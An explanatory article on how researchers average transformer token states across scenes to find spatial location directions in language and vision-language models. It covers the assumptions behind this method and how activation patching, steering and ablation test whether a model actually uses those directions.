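# Averaging across contexts to find spatial geometry in transformer activations, and testing whether the model uses it

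## Background: token states, directions and the question of use

Language models can answer questions about where things are, such as "Is the cup to the left or right of the lamp?" To answer without guessing, a model has to get the positions of both objects from an image or a description and compare them. Its intermediate results are long lists of numbers, called vectors. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks, have tried to find where these vectors encode the positions. One method is to average the vectors for each place over many scenes, so that whatever varies freely between the scenes cancels out. The averages for different places often form a row, a grid or a map.

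Such a layout raises two questions. The first is whether it reflects the scene or is an artifact of the averaging or plotting. The second is whether the model uses it when it answers. Answering the first does not settle the second, because a model can contain an accurate map that has no effect on its output.

### From the question to the answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The question about the cup has twelve tokens if each word is one token and the question mark is another. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token. In the Llama-2 language models studied in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), this vector has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries. At this point the vector for "cup" depends only on the word and contains no information about any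 particular cup.

The layers of the network change that. Each layer adds two things to each token's vector, and in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly shortened, the step is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the token's vector after the previous layer, $a_\ell$ is the contribution of the attention heads, and $m_\ell$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. After any layer, the vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers take their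 input from it and add their output to it. A token state is a token's vector in this stream after a given layer.

Since an MLP handles one token at a time, anything that the state of "cup" contains about the rest of the text must have come through attention. A layer has many attention heads, which run in parallel. To update token $i$, a head gives each available token $j$ a weight $A_{ij}$, according to how well a vector computed from token $i$ (the query) matches one computed from token $j$ (the key). The weights add up to one. The head then adds to the state of token $i$ the vector

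$$\Delta h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V h_j$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices fixed in training. In effect the head copies information from one place in the text to another. As Elhage and colleagues note, the choice of where to copy from (the weights $A_{ij}$) is separate from the choice of what to copy (the two matrices).

Suppose the text before the question reads "The cup is at the left end of the shelf and the lamp is at the right end." An attention head that updates the state of "cup" in the question could put most of its weight on "left end", and that state would then contain information about the cup's position. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the states of the description's tokens cannot depend on the question that follows.

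*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) splits the task into two computations, recovering where the two objects are and assigning them their roles. The cup is the target, the object to locate, and the lamp is the reference. If the question names them the other way round, the correct answer flips even though neither object has moved. The model answers from the state of the last token, which it converts into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Information about the cup and the lamp in earlier states must reach that last state, directly or through other tokens, before it can affect the choice between "left" and "right".

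### Images as tokens

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also receives images. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns the image into a sequence of vectors that correspond to small patches of it. The VLM projects these vectors into the space of the word vectors and places them before the text. It then processes them like any other tokens. Each has a state, each layer adds to that state, and attention heads can copy from it. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) calls the part that processes the combined sequence the language model backbone.

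If the model is given a photograph instead of the description, the position of the cup could therefore be represented in several places. The obvious candidates are the tokens for the patches that show the cup. Another is the word "cup" in the question, once an attention head has copied information there. The patches that show bare table beside the cup may also carry information about it, since a vision encoder can mix information between patches before the language model receives them. A researcher who refers to "the state of the cup" has to specify which tokens and which layer they mean.

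### Directions and probes

A token state is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Its individual entries have no special role in the residual stream, because rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for directions instead of single entries.

We can subtract the state of "cup" when the cup is on the left from its state when the cup is on the right, and do the same for a lamp, a vase and a book. If the four differences are nearly parallel, then left-to-right position has a direction that does not depend on the object. To measure how far along this direction a state lies, we project the state onto it by taking the dot product of the state with a vector of length one in that direction.

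Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that people have called a concept linear in three senses: differences like those between right and left fall on a common line, a linear formula can read the concept from the states, or adding a suitable vector to the states changes this concept in the output and no other. Park and colleagues prove that these senses connect under stated assumptions, but a direction from an actual model may satisfy one and fail another. Not every concept has a direction. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples and treat linearity as an approximation that works in some settings.

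The linear formula that reads a concept from the states is a linear probe. For position it has the form

$$\hat{y} = W h + b$$

where $h$ is a token state and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted coordinate, say 0 at the left edge of the picture and 1 at the right. A researcher collects states for objects whose positions are known, chooses $W$ and $b$ to make the predictions as accurate as possible, and then tries the formula on states that played no part in the fitting. If it predicts well there, position is linearly decodable from the states. With thousands of entries to draw on, a probe can easily fit accidents of the sample, so the test on fresh states is essential. Many researchers also penalise large entries in $W$, a method known as ridge regression.

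Researchers train probes on the true coordinates, which is a particular weakness when looking for maps. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of a model that has a separate direction for each country but no information about where the countries lie. A probe could still draw a passable world map from the model's states by assigning each country's direction that country's latitude and longitude, so the geometry would be in the probe and not in the model. Averaging the states for each place is less exposed to this problem because the researcher only needs to know which states belong to the same place, not which places are next to each other.

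### Why position is hard to see

The usual way to look at a set of token states is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the mean of the vectors and finds the direction along which they spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A plot of the first two components gives a two-dimensional view of a space with too many dimensions to visualize directly.

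Applied to raw states, PCA will tend to show what the objects are and hide where they are. Four invented states with two entries each make the reason plain:

| Object and place | State |
|---|---|
| Cup, left | (10, −1) |
| Cup, right | (10, 1) |
| Lamp, left | (−10, −1) |
| Lamp, right | (−10, 1) |

The first entry depends on the object and the second on its position. The variance is 100 along the first entry and 1 along the second, so object identity accounts for 99% of the total variance. The two cup states are 2 units apart, while the cup on the left and the lamp on the left are 20 apart. The first principal component separates cups from lamps but does not distinguish left from right.

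In this toy case the second component would still reveal position. In a real model, an object's identity takes up many directions, including those for its name, colour and shape, and position may appear only in a much later component. In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, Wang and Gao (2026) describe the position information in VLMs as overshadowed by colour and shape, so they remove the identity part of the states before looking for a layout.

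Position can matter to the model even if it accounts for only a small share of the variance. A later layer's weights can amplify a difference of 2 in the second entry by any factor and ignore the first entry. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that PCA and several related methods in effect treat variance as a measure of how much a signal matters, although a network can rely equally on two features and give one of them far more variance. A PCA plot is dominated by whatever varies most in the sample, which depends partly on how the researcher chose the sample.

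### Dirichlet energy

Plots also leave a good deal to the eye. Dirichlet energy puts a number on how well a set of vectors respects a layout. The researcher decides which points are neighbours and adds up the squared distances between their vectors:

$$E = \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

The energy is the sum of the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring places, so it is low when neighbours have similar vectors. Suppose a shelf has three places, left, middle and right, and the middle neighbours the other two. If their vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If the middle and right vectors are swapped, the distance from left to middle becomes 2 and the energy rises to 4 + 1 = 5.

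The raw energy depends on the length of the vectors as well as their arrangement. Halving every vector cuts it from 2 to 0.5. Giving all three places the same vector brings it to zero, a trivial solution mentioned by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, that leaves no layout. Wang and Gao therefore divide the energy by its average over many random reassignments of the vectors to the objects. The three vectors on the shelf have six possible orders, of which two give an energy of 2 and four give 5, so the average is 4 and the ratio is 0.5. Shrinking all the vectors by the same factor doesn't change the ratio. A ratio below 1 means that the vectors fit the layout better than a random assignment does on average. With only three places, though, a third of the possible orders give the lowest energy, so the measure becomes informative only with more points.

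Papers define the energy differently, so values from two papers are rarely comparable. Park and colleagues sum over $i$ and $j$ in both orders, which counts each pair of neighbours twice and would give 4 for the shelf instead of 2. Wang and Gao multiply by ½ to undo the double counting. They also include every pair of objects, giving less weight to pairs that are further apart in the scene.

### Decodable and used information

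A model that answers "left" to every question about left and right may still store the position of a cup in its state for the word "cup", copied there from the image. A probe may decode that position without error, but the model does not use it to answer the question, since the answer would be the same wherever the cup stood. An inert representation is information that is present in the states but has no causal effect on the response at hand.

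What one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer cancels it, so a probe can find information that the model used for a different purpose or not at all. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) concluded that models can encode a property incidentally, in which case a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what they rely on.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the difference in terms of causal inference. Decodability is an association, such as one type of state occurring with cups on the left and another with cups on the right. Use is a claim about what would happen to the answer if someone changed the states. Even strong evidence of an association does not establish use, so a researcher has to test for it by replacing, adding to or removing part of a state during the computation and observing the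 answer.

A model that uses position may not use the direction that a particular probe has found. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) stresses that a probe can decode a variable along a direction that plays no part in the network's computation. Showing that the model uses the variable and showing that it uses the direction therefore require separate evidence. Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a "representation" insofar as researchers can consistently decode the expected information from it and intervening on it changes the system's behaviour in the expected way.

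## How averaging separates position from identity, and what it assumes

In the invented states of the cup and the lamp, one entry depended on the object and the other on the place, so anyone could read off the position. Real token states have no such tidy division. To separate the two, researchers treat a state as a sum of parts and choose the scenes so that the unwanted parts cancel. For an object $o$ at place $p$, the sum is

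$$h = c + u(o) + v(p) + w(o,p) + r + \varepsilon$$

The constant $c$ is the same in every state. The identity component $u(o)$ depends on what the object is, and the position component $v(p)$ depends on where it is. The interaction $w(o,p)$ is what a particular object at a particular place adds beyond their separate contributions. The term $r$ comes from the rest of the context, such as the other objects in the scene or the wording of the question. The last term, noise, covers all the differences between scenes that the researcher has not listed, because a transformer computes the same state every time it processes the same input.

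The terms are not unique, because adding a vector to the position component of every place and subtracting it from $c$ leaves every state unchanged. The data therefore determine only differences between places, such as how "left" differs from "right" or from the average place, and not a vector for "left" on its own. To make the terms unique, the position components are set by convention to average to zero over the places, the identity components to average to zero over the objects, and the interactions to average to zero over either.

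### Averaging in two steps

Suppose that each of $K$ objects appears equally often at each of $P$ places, while everything else varies at random. Let $h(o,p)$ be the average state of object $o$ over the scenes that put it at place $p$. The first step averages each object over the places:

$$\bar h(o) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p h(o,p) \approx c + u(o)$$

The position components and the interactions cancel. The rest of the context contributes about the same average to every object and place, so it becomes part of the constant. The second step subtracts each object's mean from its states and averages the remainders over the objects:

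$$\hat v(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_o \left[h(o,p) - \bar h(o)\right] \approx v(p)$$

The result is one vector for each place, its location ID. Kang and colleagues use these two steps to compute what they call spatial IDs for the 16 cells of a 4-by-4 grid. Song and colleagues subtract the mean state of all objects of the same color and shape, such as red circles, and then average the remainders for each location label.

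Wang and Gao reason that the position components cancel in the first step because their scenes place objects uniformly at random, so the components' expected value is zero. Random placement alone ensures only that they have the same average for every object. The convention then makes their expected value zero by moving that average into the constant.

In a simple example, a cup has identity component (3, 0), a lamp has (−3, 0), and the position components are (0, −1) for left and (0, 1) for right. All other terms are zero. The cup's state is (3, −1) on the left and (3, 1) on the right, so its mean is (3, 0). Subtracting that mean gives (0, −1) and (0, 1). The same steps give the same two vectors for the lamp, so these are the location IDs. The distance between them is 2, the same as between the original position components.

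The first step, subtracting the object means, matters only when the data are unbalanced. Here each side has as many cups as lamps, so even without that step the states on the left average to (0, −1) and the states on the right average to (0, 1).

### When objects have favorite places

In photographs, lamps are more often above tables than below them. Suppose the cup is on the left in three of its four scenes and the lamp is on the right in three of its four. The cup's mean is now (3, −0.5) and the lamp's is (−3, 0.5).

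| Object and place | Scenes | State | State minus object mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, left | 3 | (3, −1) | (0, −0.5) |
| Cup, right | 1 | (3, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| Lamp, left | 1 | (−3, −1) | (0, −1.5) |
| Lamp, right | 3 | (−3, 1) | (0, 0.5) |

The four raw states on the left average (1.5, −1) and the four on the right average (−1.5, 1). Their difference is (−3, 2), which is mostly identity because the first entry accounts for 9 of the 13 units of squared length. If we used this difference as the left-to-right direction, a lamp on the left (dot product 7) would appear further right than a cup on the right (dot product −7).

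Subtracting the object means removes the first entry and restores the direction. But the remainders now average (0, −0.75) on the left and (0, 0.75) on the right, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.5. The cup is usually on the left, so its mean contains some "left", which the subtraction removes along with the identity. For two objects and two places in equal numbers, the subtraction multiplies the gap by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between object and place. Here $|\rho| = 0.5$. If each object were on its usual side in nine scenes out of ten, the gap would shrink from 2 to 0.72.

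A joint least-squares fit avoids the loss. It chooses the constant, the identity components and the position components together, so as to minimize

$$\sum_s \lVert h_s - c - u(o_s) - v(p_s) \rVert^2$$

over all scenes $s$. In the example the true components fit every state exactly, and the fit recovers the gap of 2. There is a simpler remedy when every object appears at least once at every place: average the remainders for each object separately and then give all objects equal weight, as in the formula for $\hat v(p)$. On the left this gives the average of −0.5 and −1.5, which is −1, and on the right it gives 1.

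The joint fit also works if some combinations are missing. If a cup appears only on the left and in the middle, and a lamp only in the middle and on the right, the fit can find the step from left to right by adding the cup's step from left to middle to the lamp's step from middle to right. But if the cup is always on the left and the lamp always on the right, no calculation can separate the effect of position from that of identity.

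Researchers can detect the problem before averaging by counting how often each object occurs at each place. If they generate their own scenes, they can prevent it. Wang and Gao sample each object's color and shape independently of its position, so its appearance carries no information about where it is.

### Subtracting the mean or projecting out the subspace

Wang and Gao use the object means differently. They collect the mean state for every combination of color and shape, find the subspace that these means span, and delete everything that lies in it:

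$$\tilde h = h - W W^\top h$$

The columns of $W$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the identity subspace. Subtraction shifts all the states of one object by the same vector, while projection removes the component in the identity subspace from every state.

For the balanced cup and lamp, both methods give the same location IDs, because identity occupies only the first entry and position only the second. If the position components are instead (−1, −1) for left and (1, 1) for right, subtracting the object means still recovers the full difference of (2, 2). Projection deletes the first entry and leaves (0, 2), which has half the squared length. If the position signal lay entirely along the first entry, projection would remove it completely, and the researcher might conclude that the model does not represent position.

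How much this matters depends on the overlap between the two signals. Wang and Gao remove 23 directions from a space of roughly 4,000 dimensions, so a position signal pointing in a random direction would lose only about 0.6% of its squared length. But a trained network may not arrange its signals at random. One can easily measure the overlap by estimating the location IDs by subtraction, then calculating what share of their squared length lies in the identity subspace.

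Projection has an advantage when the strength of the identity signal varies. If the cup's identity component is (3, 0) in half the scenes and (4, 0) in the others, subtracting the mean leaves −0.5 or 0.5 in the first entry, while projection removes the identity component completely.

### Binding IDs

The averaging method comes from work on a different problem. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), a language model is given a text saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, the model has to keep track of which name belongs with which country. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it gives the name and country in each pair the same binding ID, a label that does not depend on the particular name or country, and later looks for the country whose label matches that of the name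 in the question.

They also proposed that the model adds this label to the state as a vector. For a country $a$ in pair number $k$, counting from zero, the state would be

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

with a corresponding formula for names. This is the additive decomposition with the pair number in place of $p$. To estimate $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$, they averaged the difference between the states of the second and the first country over 500 samples. The countries varied from text to text, so their identities canceled. As with location IDs, the calculation gives only the difference between two labels and never a label by itself.

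Feng and Steinhardt tested the decomposition by exchanging the countries' labels, adding the difference to the state of the first country and subtracting it from the state of the second. If the decomposition holds, the model should then answer as if Alice lived in Thailand. In the LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the names' labels had the same effect, and exchanging both sets, which should cancel out, brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing, so the effect depended on the vector's direction.

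The binding vectors also had a geometry. Mixtures of the vectors for different pairs worked as labels if the two pairs in the text received vectors far enough apart. When the vectors were close together, the model's accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance for two pairs. Binding vectors from one task also worked in another. In texts with three pairs, vectors estimated from sentences about favorite foods gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for vectors estimated from the capitals task itself and 31% for random vectors.

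When Feng and Steinhardt altered the positional encoding so that two names appeared to have swapped places in the text, the model's answers hardly changed. The label therefore indicates the pair, not simply the word's position. They call this finding "position independence", which is unrelated to the balance between objects and places.

They also found a task that works differently. When a multiple-choice question listed its options before the text to be classified, the state of an option such as "Negative" contained the letter of that option, with no abstract label in between. Averaging over texts with different letters would have canceled the information that the model used. Averaging discards whatever the researcher doesn't hold fixed, including variables that matter for the answer.

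Later work complicates the account of binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks and found that they combine three mechanisms. One finds an item by its order in the text, another by the word it is paired with, and the third by a pointer to the item itself. The order-based mechanism works well at the beginning and end of a text but becomes diffuse in the middle. An averaged vector for "the fifth pair" may therefore be real but explain only part of how the model finds the answer.

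Steering research uses a simpler related method, the difference of means, which subtracts the average state of one class from that of another. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) describes it as essentially the contrastive activation steering that Rimsky and others introduced in 2024. Because the method has no separate step for removing identity, it is safe if the two classes contain the same mixture of everything else, but otherwise it can produce a direction like (−3, 2).

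### Additivity

The two-step estimate can be computed whether or not the interaction term is small. Suppose that moving from left to right changes the cup's state by (0, 2) and the lamp's by (0, −2). The two shifts cancel in the average, so the location IDs for left and right are identical, even though position is perfectly decodable for either object. In less extreme cases, the average describes no object well.

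The simplest check uses two objects and two places. If the state is additive, then

$$h(o_1,p_2) - h(o_1,p_1) - h(o_2,p_2) + h(o_2,p_1) \approx 0$$

because both objects shift by the same vector. With more objects, a researcher can compare all the shifts at once. Song and colleagues do this for a different direction, the one that separates the target of a question from its reference object, and their two measures apply equally to places. The first is the average cosine between each object's shift and the mean shift. The second is the norm ratio:

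$$\frac{\lVert \text{mean of the shifts} \rVert}{\text{mean length of the shifts}}$$

Both measures equal 1 if all objects shift by the same vector. If 36 objects shift by equal amounts in mutually perpendicular directions, both equal 1/6, even though the shifts have nothing in common. Some agreement with the mean is automatic because each shift helped to form it. Calculating the mean from some objects and the cosine from others is better, because perpendicular shifts then give zero.

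The attributes that make up an object's identity can also interact. Wang and Gao attribute about 20% of the variance among their object means to combinations of color and shape, so the state of a red cube is not just a "red" part plus a "cube" part. Wang and Gao, like Song and colleagues, avoid this problem by computing a separate mean for each combination. Subtracting one mean for red things and another for cubes would leave some identity information in the state.

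If a location ID is the same for all objects, a few objects should be enough to estimate it. When Kang and colleagues repeated their estimate with fewer than ten pairs of objects, the IDs for each location still clustered with those from the largest set. At least half of their variance lay along the two spatial axes from that set. This is good evidence of a shared component, but there may also be object-specific parts that averaging hides.

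### Variables that move with position

Averaging cancels only what varies independently of position. Anything that changes along with position ends up in the location ID, however many scenes the researcher collects.

In text, an object's position can be confounded with its order of mention. If every description lists the objects from left to right, the leftmost object is always mentioned first, and a vector for "left" cannot be distinguished from a vector for "first". It might only be a binding ID. Song and colleagues therefore describe each arrangement both from left to right and from right to left, and label the objects by their place in the scene, so that order of mention cancels in the average.

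Neighboring words and objects raise the same problem. In a scene with two objects and two places, when one object is on the left, the other is always on the right. If the state of "cup" contains information about the other object's position, that information becomes part of the cup's location ID. Song and colleagues' two-object scenes have this property by design. The link is much weaker on the grid used by Kang and colleagues, because the second object can occupy any of the other 15 cells. Its average position is on the opposite side of the grid's center from the first object, but only 1/15 as far from the center. If words that are neighbors in the text are also neighbors in the layout, mixing between neighboring states can even make a layout appear in the averages.

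Size and visibility are harder to separate from position in pictures. Distant objects look smaller and nearer ones may hide them, so a component that seems to represent depth might instead represent apparent size. Wang and Gao draw the size of each object at random and keep objects from overlapping on the floor, but perspective still makes the same cube look smaller when it is further from the camera. Kang and colleagues checked the effect of size by estimating IDs from objects 80, 128 and 176 pixels across. The axes from the medium-sized objects accounted for 10 to 20 percentage points less of the variance in the other two sets, though still at least half. The IDs for each place also stayed close to one another when the question changed from "Is the x to the left or right of the y?" to one asking only whether the objects were in the image.

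A common safeguard is to shuffle the location labels and repeat the whole calculation. Song and colleagues found that their location IDs predicted the places of objects in new scenes far better than IDs from shuffled labels. This rules out patterns that arise by chance or from having many dimensions to fit. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any variable correlated with position, so ruling out such a variable requires scenes in which it and position vary separately.

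### The token, the layer and the number of scenes

Averaging is useful only if the states come from tokens that carry the relevant information. The word "thermometer" is one token in some models, while others split it into "therm" and "ometer". Kang and colleagues use the last piece, which is sensible because it is the only piece that can receive information from the whole word. Feng and Steinhardt also found binding information in the token after the name, and included that token in their interventions.

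Kang and colleagues also estimated location IDs from the words "left" and "right" in the question. Adding these IDs to the states of the object words steered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in 51% of cases, compared with 81% for IDs estimated from the object words themselves. Some position information had evidently spread to other tokens, but most of it was in the object words.

The choice of layer matters just as much, because the location IDs for the word "cup" in a question are all zero until attention has brought position information to that token. Researchers usually repeat the estimate at every layer and test each set of IDs on new scenes. If they report the best layer, they should choose it on one set of scenes and measure its performance on another.

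The error from noise falls as one over the square root of the number of scenes, as Wang and Gao note for their object means. In a space with thousands of dimensions, small errors in every entry add up to a long vector. If the noise in a state has a typical length of 20 and the gap between left and right is 2, an average over 100 scenes has an error of about 2, as large as the gap. With 10,000 scenes, the error is about 0.2. A researcher can check whether there are enough scenes by splitting them into two halves and comparing the location IDs from each. If the IDs point in different directions, there are too few scenes.

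Estimating a position component that applies to objects in general requires many objects, not just many scenes. Ten thousand pictures of the same five objects give a precise average for those five, but the interaction terms of a sixth may be quite different. Kang and colleagues used 55 objects across 86,400 images, so the number of objects limits the estimate far more than the number of images does.

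### Curved geometry

The decomposition does not require the position components to lie on a straight line. Suppose that left, middle and right have the components (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), three points on a half circle. Averaging recovers all three, but summarizing them by a single direction, the difference between right and left, gives (2, 0) and loses the variation in the second entry. The point halfway between left and right is (0, 0), where no object's state lies. Steering along the straight line would move a state through that point, so some researchers steer along the curve instead.

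Comparing successive steps shows whether a layout bends. On the half circle, the step from left to middle is (1, 1) and the step from middle to right is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the first. On a straight line, the two steps would be parallel.

Sarfati and colleagues found this kind of bending in Llama 3.2. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers its predictions for the next one matched that distribution. They collected the model's states for distributions with different means and standard deviations. As the mean went from 300 to 700, the states followed a smooth, strongly curved path. Linear probes could still distinguish the means with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer, so high probe accuracy is not evidence that the path is straight. A probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less and less accurate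 on pairs further along the path.

A second experiment by the same researchers tested additivity. They measured how the average state changed with the mean while the standard deviation stayed at 100, and how it changed with the standard deviation while the mean stayed at 500. If the two effects are additive, then

$$c(\mu,\sigma) \approx c(500,100) + u(\mu) + v(\sigma)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two measured changes. The states predicted by this sum did not match the actual averages for other combinations, possibly because the two parameters interact. For a spatial layout, the corresponding mistake would be to measure one row and one column of a grid and assume that they determine the corners. Averaging each cell separately, as Kang and colleagues do, avoids that assumption. It still assumes that a given cell has the same effect on every object.

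Image layouts do not seem quite flat either. Kang and colleagues tried to predict their location IDs from the vectors that encode the positions of image patches. In three models, two dimensions of those vectors explained only 46% to 61% of the variance in the IDs, while three explained 85% to 90%. They suggest that the third dimension represents distance from the center. If so, the grid would be shaped like a shallow bowl, and a two-dimensional plot would hide the curve.

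Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, question whether one set of directions can serve for the whole space. They divide it into as many as 32,000 regions, each with its own center and its own ten directions of variation. A state in region $k$ has the form

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the center, the columns of $W_k$ are the directions and $z$ contains the coordinates within the region. The additive decomposition is a special case in which the center depends on the object and every region has the same directions, used in the same way for position. If the cup and the lamp belong to regions with different directions, moving each of them to the right changes its state in a different way, and the interaction term is large.

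Shafran and colleagues fitted this description to 100 million states from each of several layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some regions were narrow, such as one centered on the token "National", and others covered broad themes such as films. As the number of regions increased, most of those in Gemma became narrow, while most of those in Llama remained broad even with 32,000. The experiments did not examine the positions of objects, and neighboring regions may share a direction for position even if each also has its own directions. Comparing the shifts of individual objects would show whether they share one in a given model. This comparison is most needed where each word has its own region.

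## How to test whether the model uses a direction

Even if the shifts of individual objects agree, so that one left-to-right direction works for cups, lamps and vases, the model may not use that direction to answer. To find out, researchers change token states during a run and see how the answer changes. They can replace a token's state with one from another run (activation patching), add a vector to the state (steering) or remove part of the state (ablation).

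### Patching

Take two runs with the same question, "Is the cup to the left or right of the lamp?" In run A the description puts the cup on the left and the lamp on the right, and in run B it puts them the other way round. The model answers both correctly. Patching, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, then takes three steps:

1. Run the model on A and save the state of "cup" in the question after some layer, say the fifteenth.
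2. Run the model on B, but at that layer replace the state of "cup" with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and read the answer.

If the answer switches from "right" to "left", the saved state contained something that differs between the runs and that later layers use. That difference may not be the cup's position, because the lamp has moved too. Keeping the lamp in the middle of the shelf and moving only the cup removes that ambiguity.

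Patching a whole state tests a token and a layer. To test a direction $v$ of length one, we replace only the component along it:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

In the earlier example, the cup's state was (3, −1) on the left and (3, 1) on the right. Patching along (0, 1) from the left state into the right state gives (3, −1), which changes the position but not the identity.

Testing sufficiency and necessity requires a third run, C, in which the model is told only that the cup and the lamp are at opposite ends of the shelf, so it has to guess. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls copying a state from A into C "denoising". If the model then answers "left", that state was sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a state from C into A is called "noising", and if the model then has to guess, the state was necessary.

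Tests of sufficiency and necessity can give different results. Suppose two tokens each contain the cup's position. If the later layers need only one of them, either token is sufficient, but neither is necessary. If the later layers need both, each token is necessary but not sufficient on its own. The choice of uninformative run also affects the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the input can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

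### Steering and ablation

Steering needs no second run. We add a multiple of the difference between two location IDs to the state of "cup":

$$h' = h + \alpha\,[\hat v(\text{right}) - \hat v(\text{left})]$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ moves the state for the cup on the left from (3, −1) to (3, 1), which is its state when the cup is on the right. If the answer changes, a push along this direction is enough to change it, but this doesn't show that the model relies on the direction in ordinary runs. If the answer stays the same, the direction may be irrelevant, or later tokens may have gotten the cup's position from the description instead of from the word "cup" in the question.

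Ablation removes the differences along a direction and keeps everything else:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v + m\,v$$

The number $m$ is the same in every run. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several kinds of replacement, including zero, the mean over many inputs, and the value from another input. Zero is the riskiest. Suppose the component along $v$ is 4 for objects on the left and 6 for objects on the right. Setting it to zero puts every object further left than any real object, rather than erasing its position. Setting it to the mean, 5, avoids this. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns that zero ablation takes a model outside its normal range by construction.

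| Test | If the answer changes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the informative state into the uninformative run | The state is sufficient to restore the answer | The model needs something else, or looks elsewhere |
| Copy the uninformative state into the informative run | The state is necessary | The model does not use it, or has another copy |
| Steer along the direction | A push along it is sufficient to alter the answer | The direction, token, layer or dose may be wrong |
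| Ablate the direction | The model needs what varies along it | The model does not use it, or has another copy |

### What makes a test convincing

The effect has to show in the model's own answer. If the direction came from a linear probe, steering along it is certain to change the probe's reading:

$$W(h + \alpha v) + b = (Wh + b) + \alpha Wv$$

The second term is known before the experiment begins, so the result provides no information about the model. This is relevant to the later tests in rendered scenes, one of which uses a probe's reading.

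A changed answer could mean that the model uses the cup's new position, or only that the vector makes the word "right" more likely. Reversing the question distinguishes the two explanations. If we push the cup to the right and ask "Is the lamp to the left or right of the cup?", a model that uses the cup's new position should answer "left", while a bias towards the word "right" would produce "right" again.

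The test also needs a control direction of the same length. Researchers often use a random vector, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions its typical cosine with any given direction is 1/64. A random push of length 2 moves a state by about 0.03 along the position direction and probably has little effect on anything else the model uses. A direction computed from shuffled location labels is a stricter control. A direction along which the states actually vary, such as the difference between red and blue objects, scaled to the same length, is stricter still.

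The direction with the largest effect can differ from the one the model uses to represent a feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it can be almost perpendicular. Suppose the model marks an object on the right by adding (1, 0.1) to its state, and a later layer reads position by multiplying the second entry by 10. The mark changes the reading by 1. Adding (0, 1), which has nearly the same length, changes the reading by 10, although no object ever changes the state that way. The paper shows that a mismatch like this can't happen if the representing and reading vectors both have lengths close to one.

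Selectivity means that a push changes only what it should. A horizontal push on the cup should change the answer to "left or right?" without changing the answers to "above or below?" and "What color is the cup?" Park and colleagues tested this in LLaMA-2 for concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and capitalization, with contexts like "Long live the". Adding a male-to-female vector raised the score of "queen" relative to "king" but barely changed the score of "King" relative to "king". However, they added the vector after the last layer, where the model converts states into word scores by a simple multiplication. A push on "cup" in a middle layer passes through many more layers, so its side effects are harder to predict.

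The dose should be close in size to differences that occur naturally, which for location IDs means about $\alpha = 1$. It also helps to report results for the whole range of doses from zero upward. Park and colleagues did this in five steps, and "queen" became the most likely next word at half their largest dose. An effect that appears only at $\alpha = 10$, where the cup's state would be (3, 19), is poor evidence about how the model treats a cup on the right.

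Finally, the direction should work on objects, wordings and tasks that were not used to estimate it. For example, a vector estimated from "left or right?" questions could be tested on "Which object is nearest the right-hand end?", where neither "left" nor "right" is a possible answer. If the vector works only with the original wording, it may reflect that question format rather than position.

### States outside the normal range

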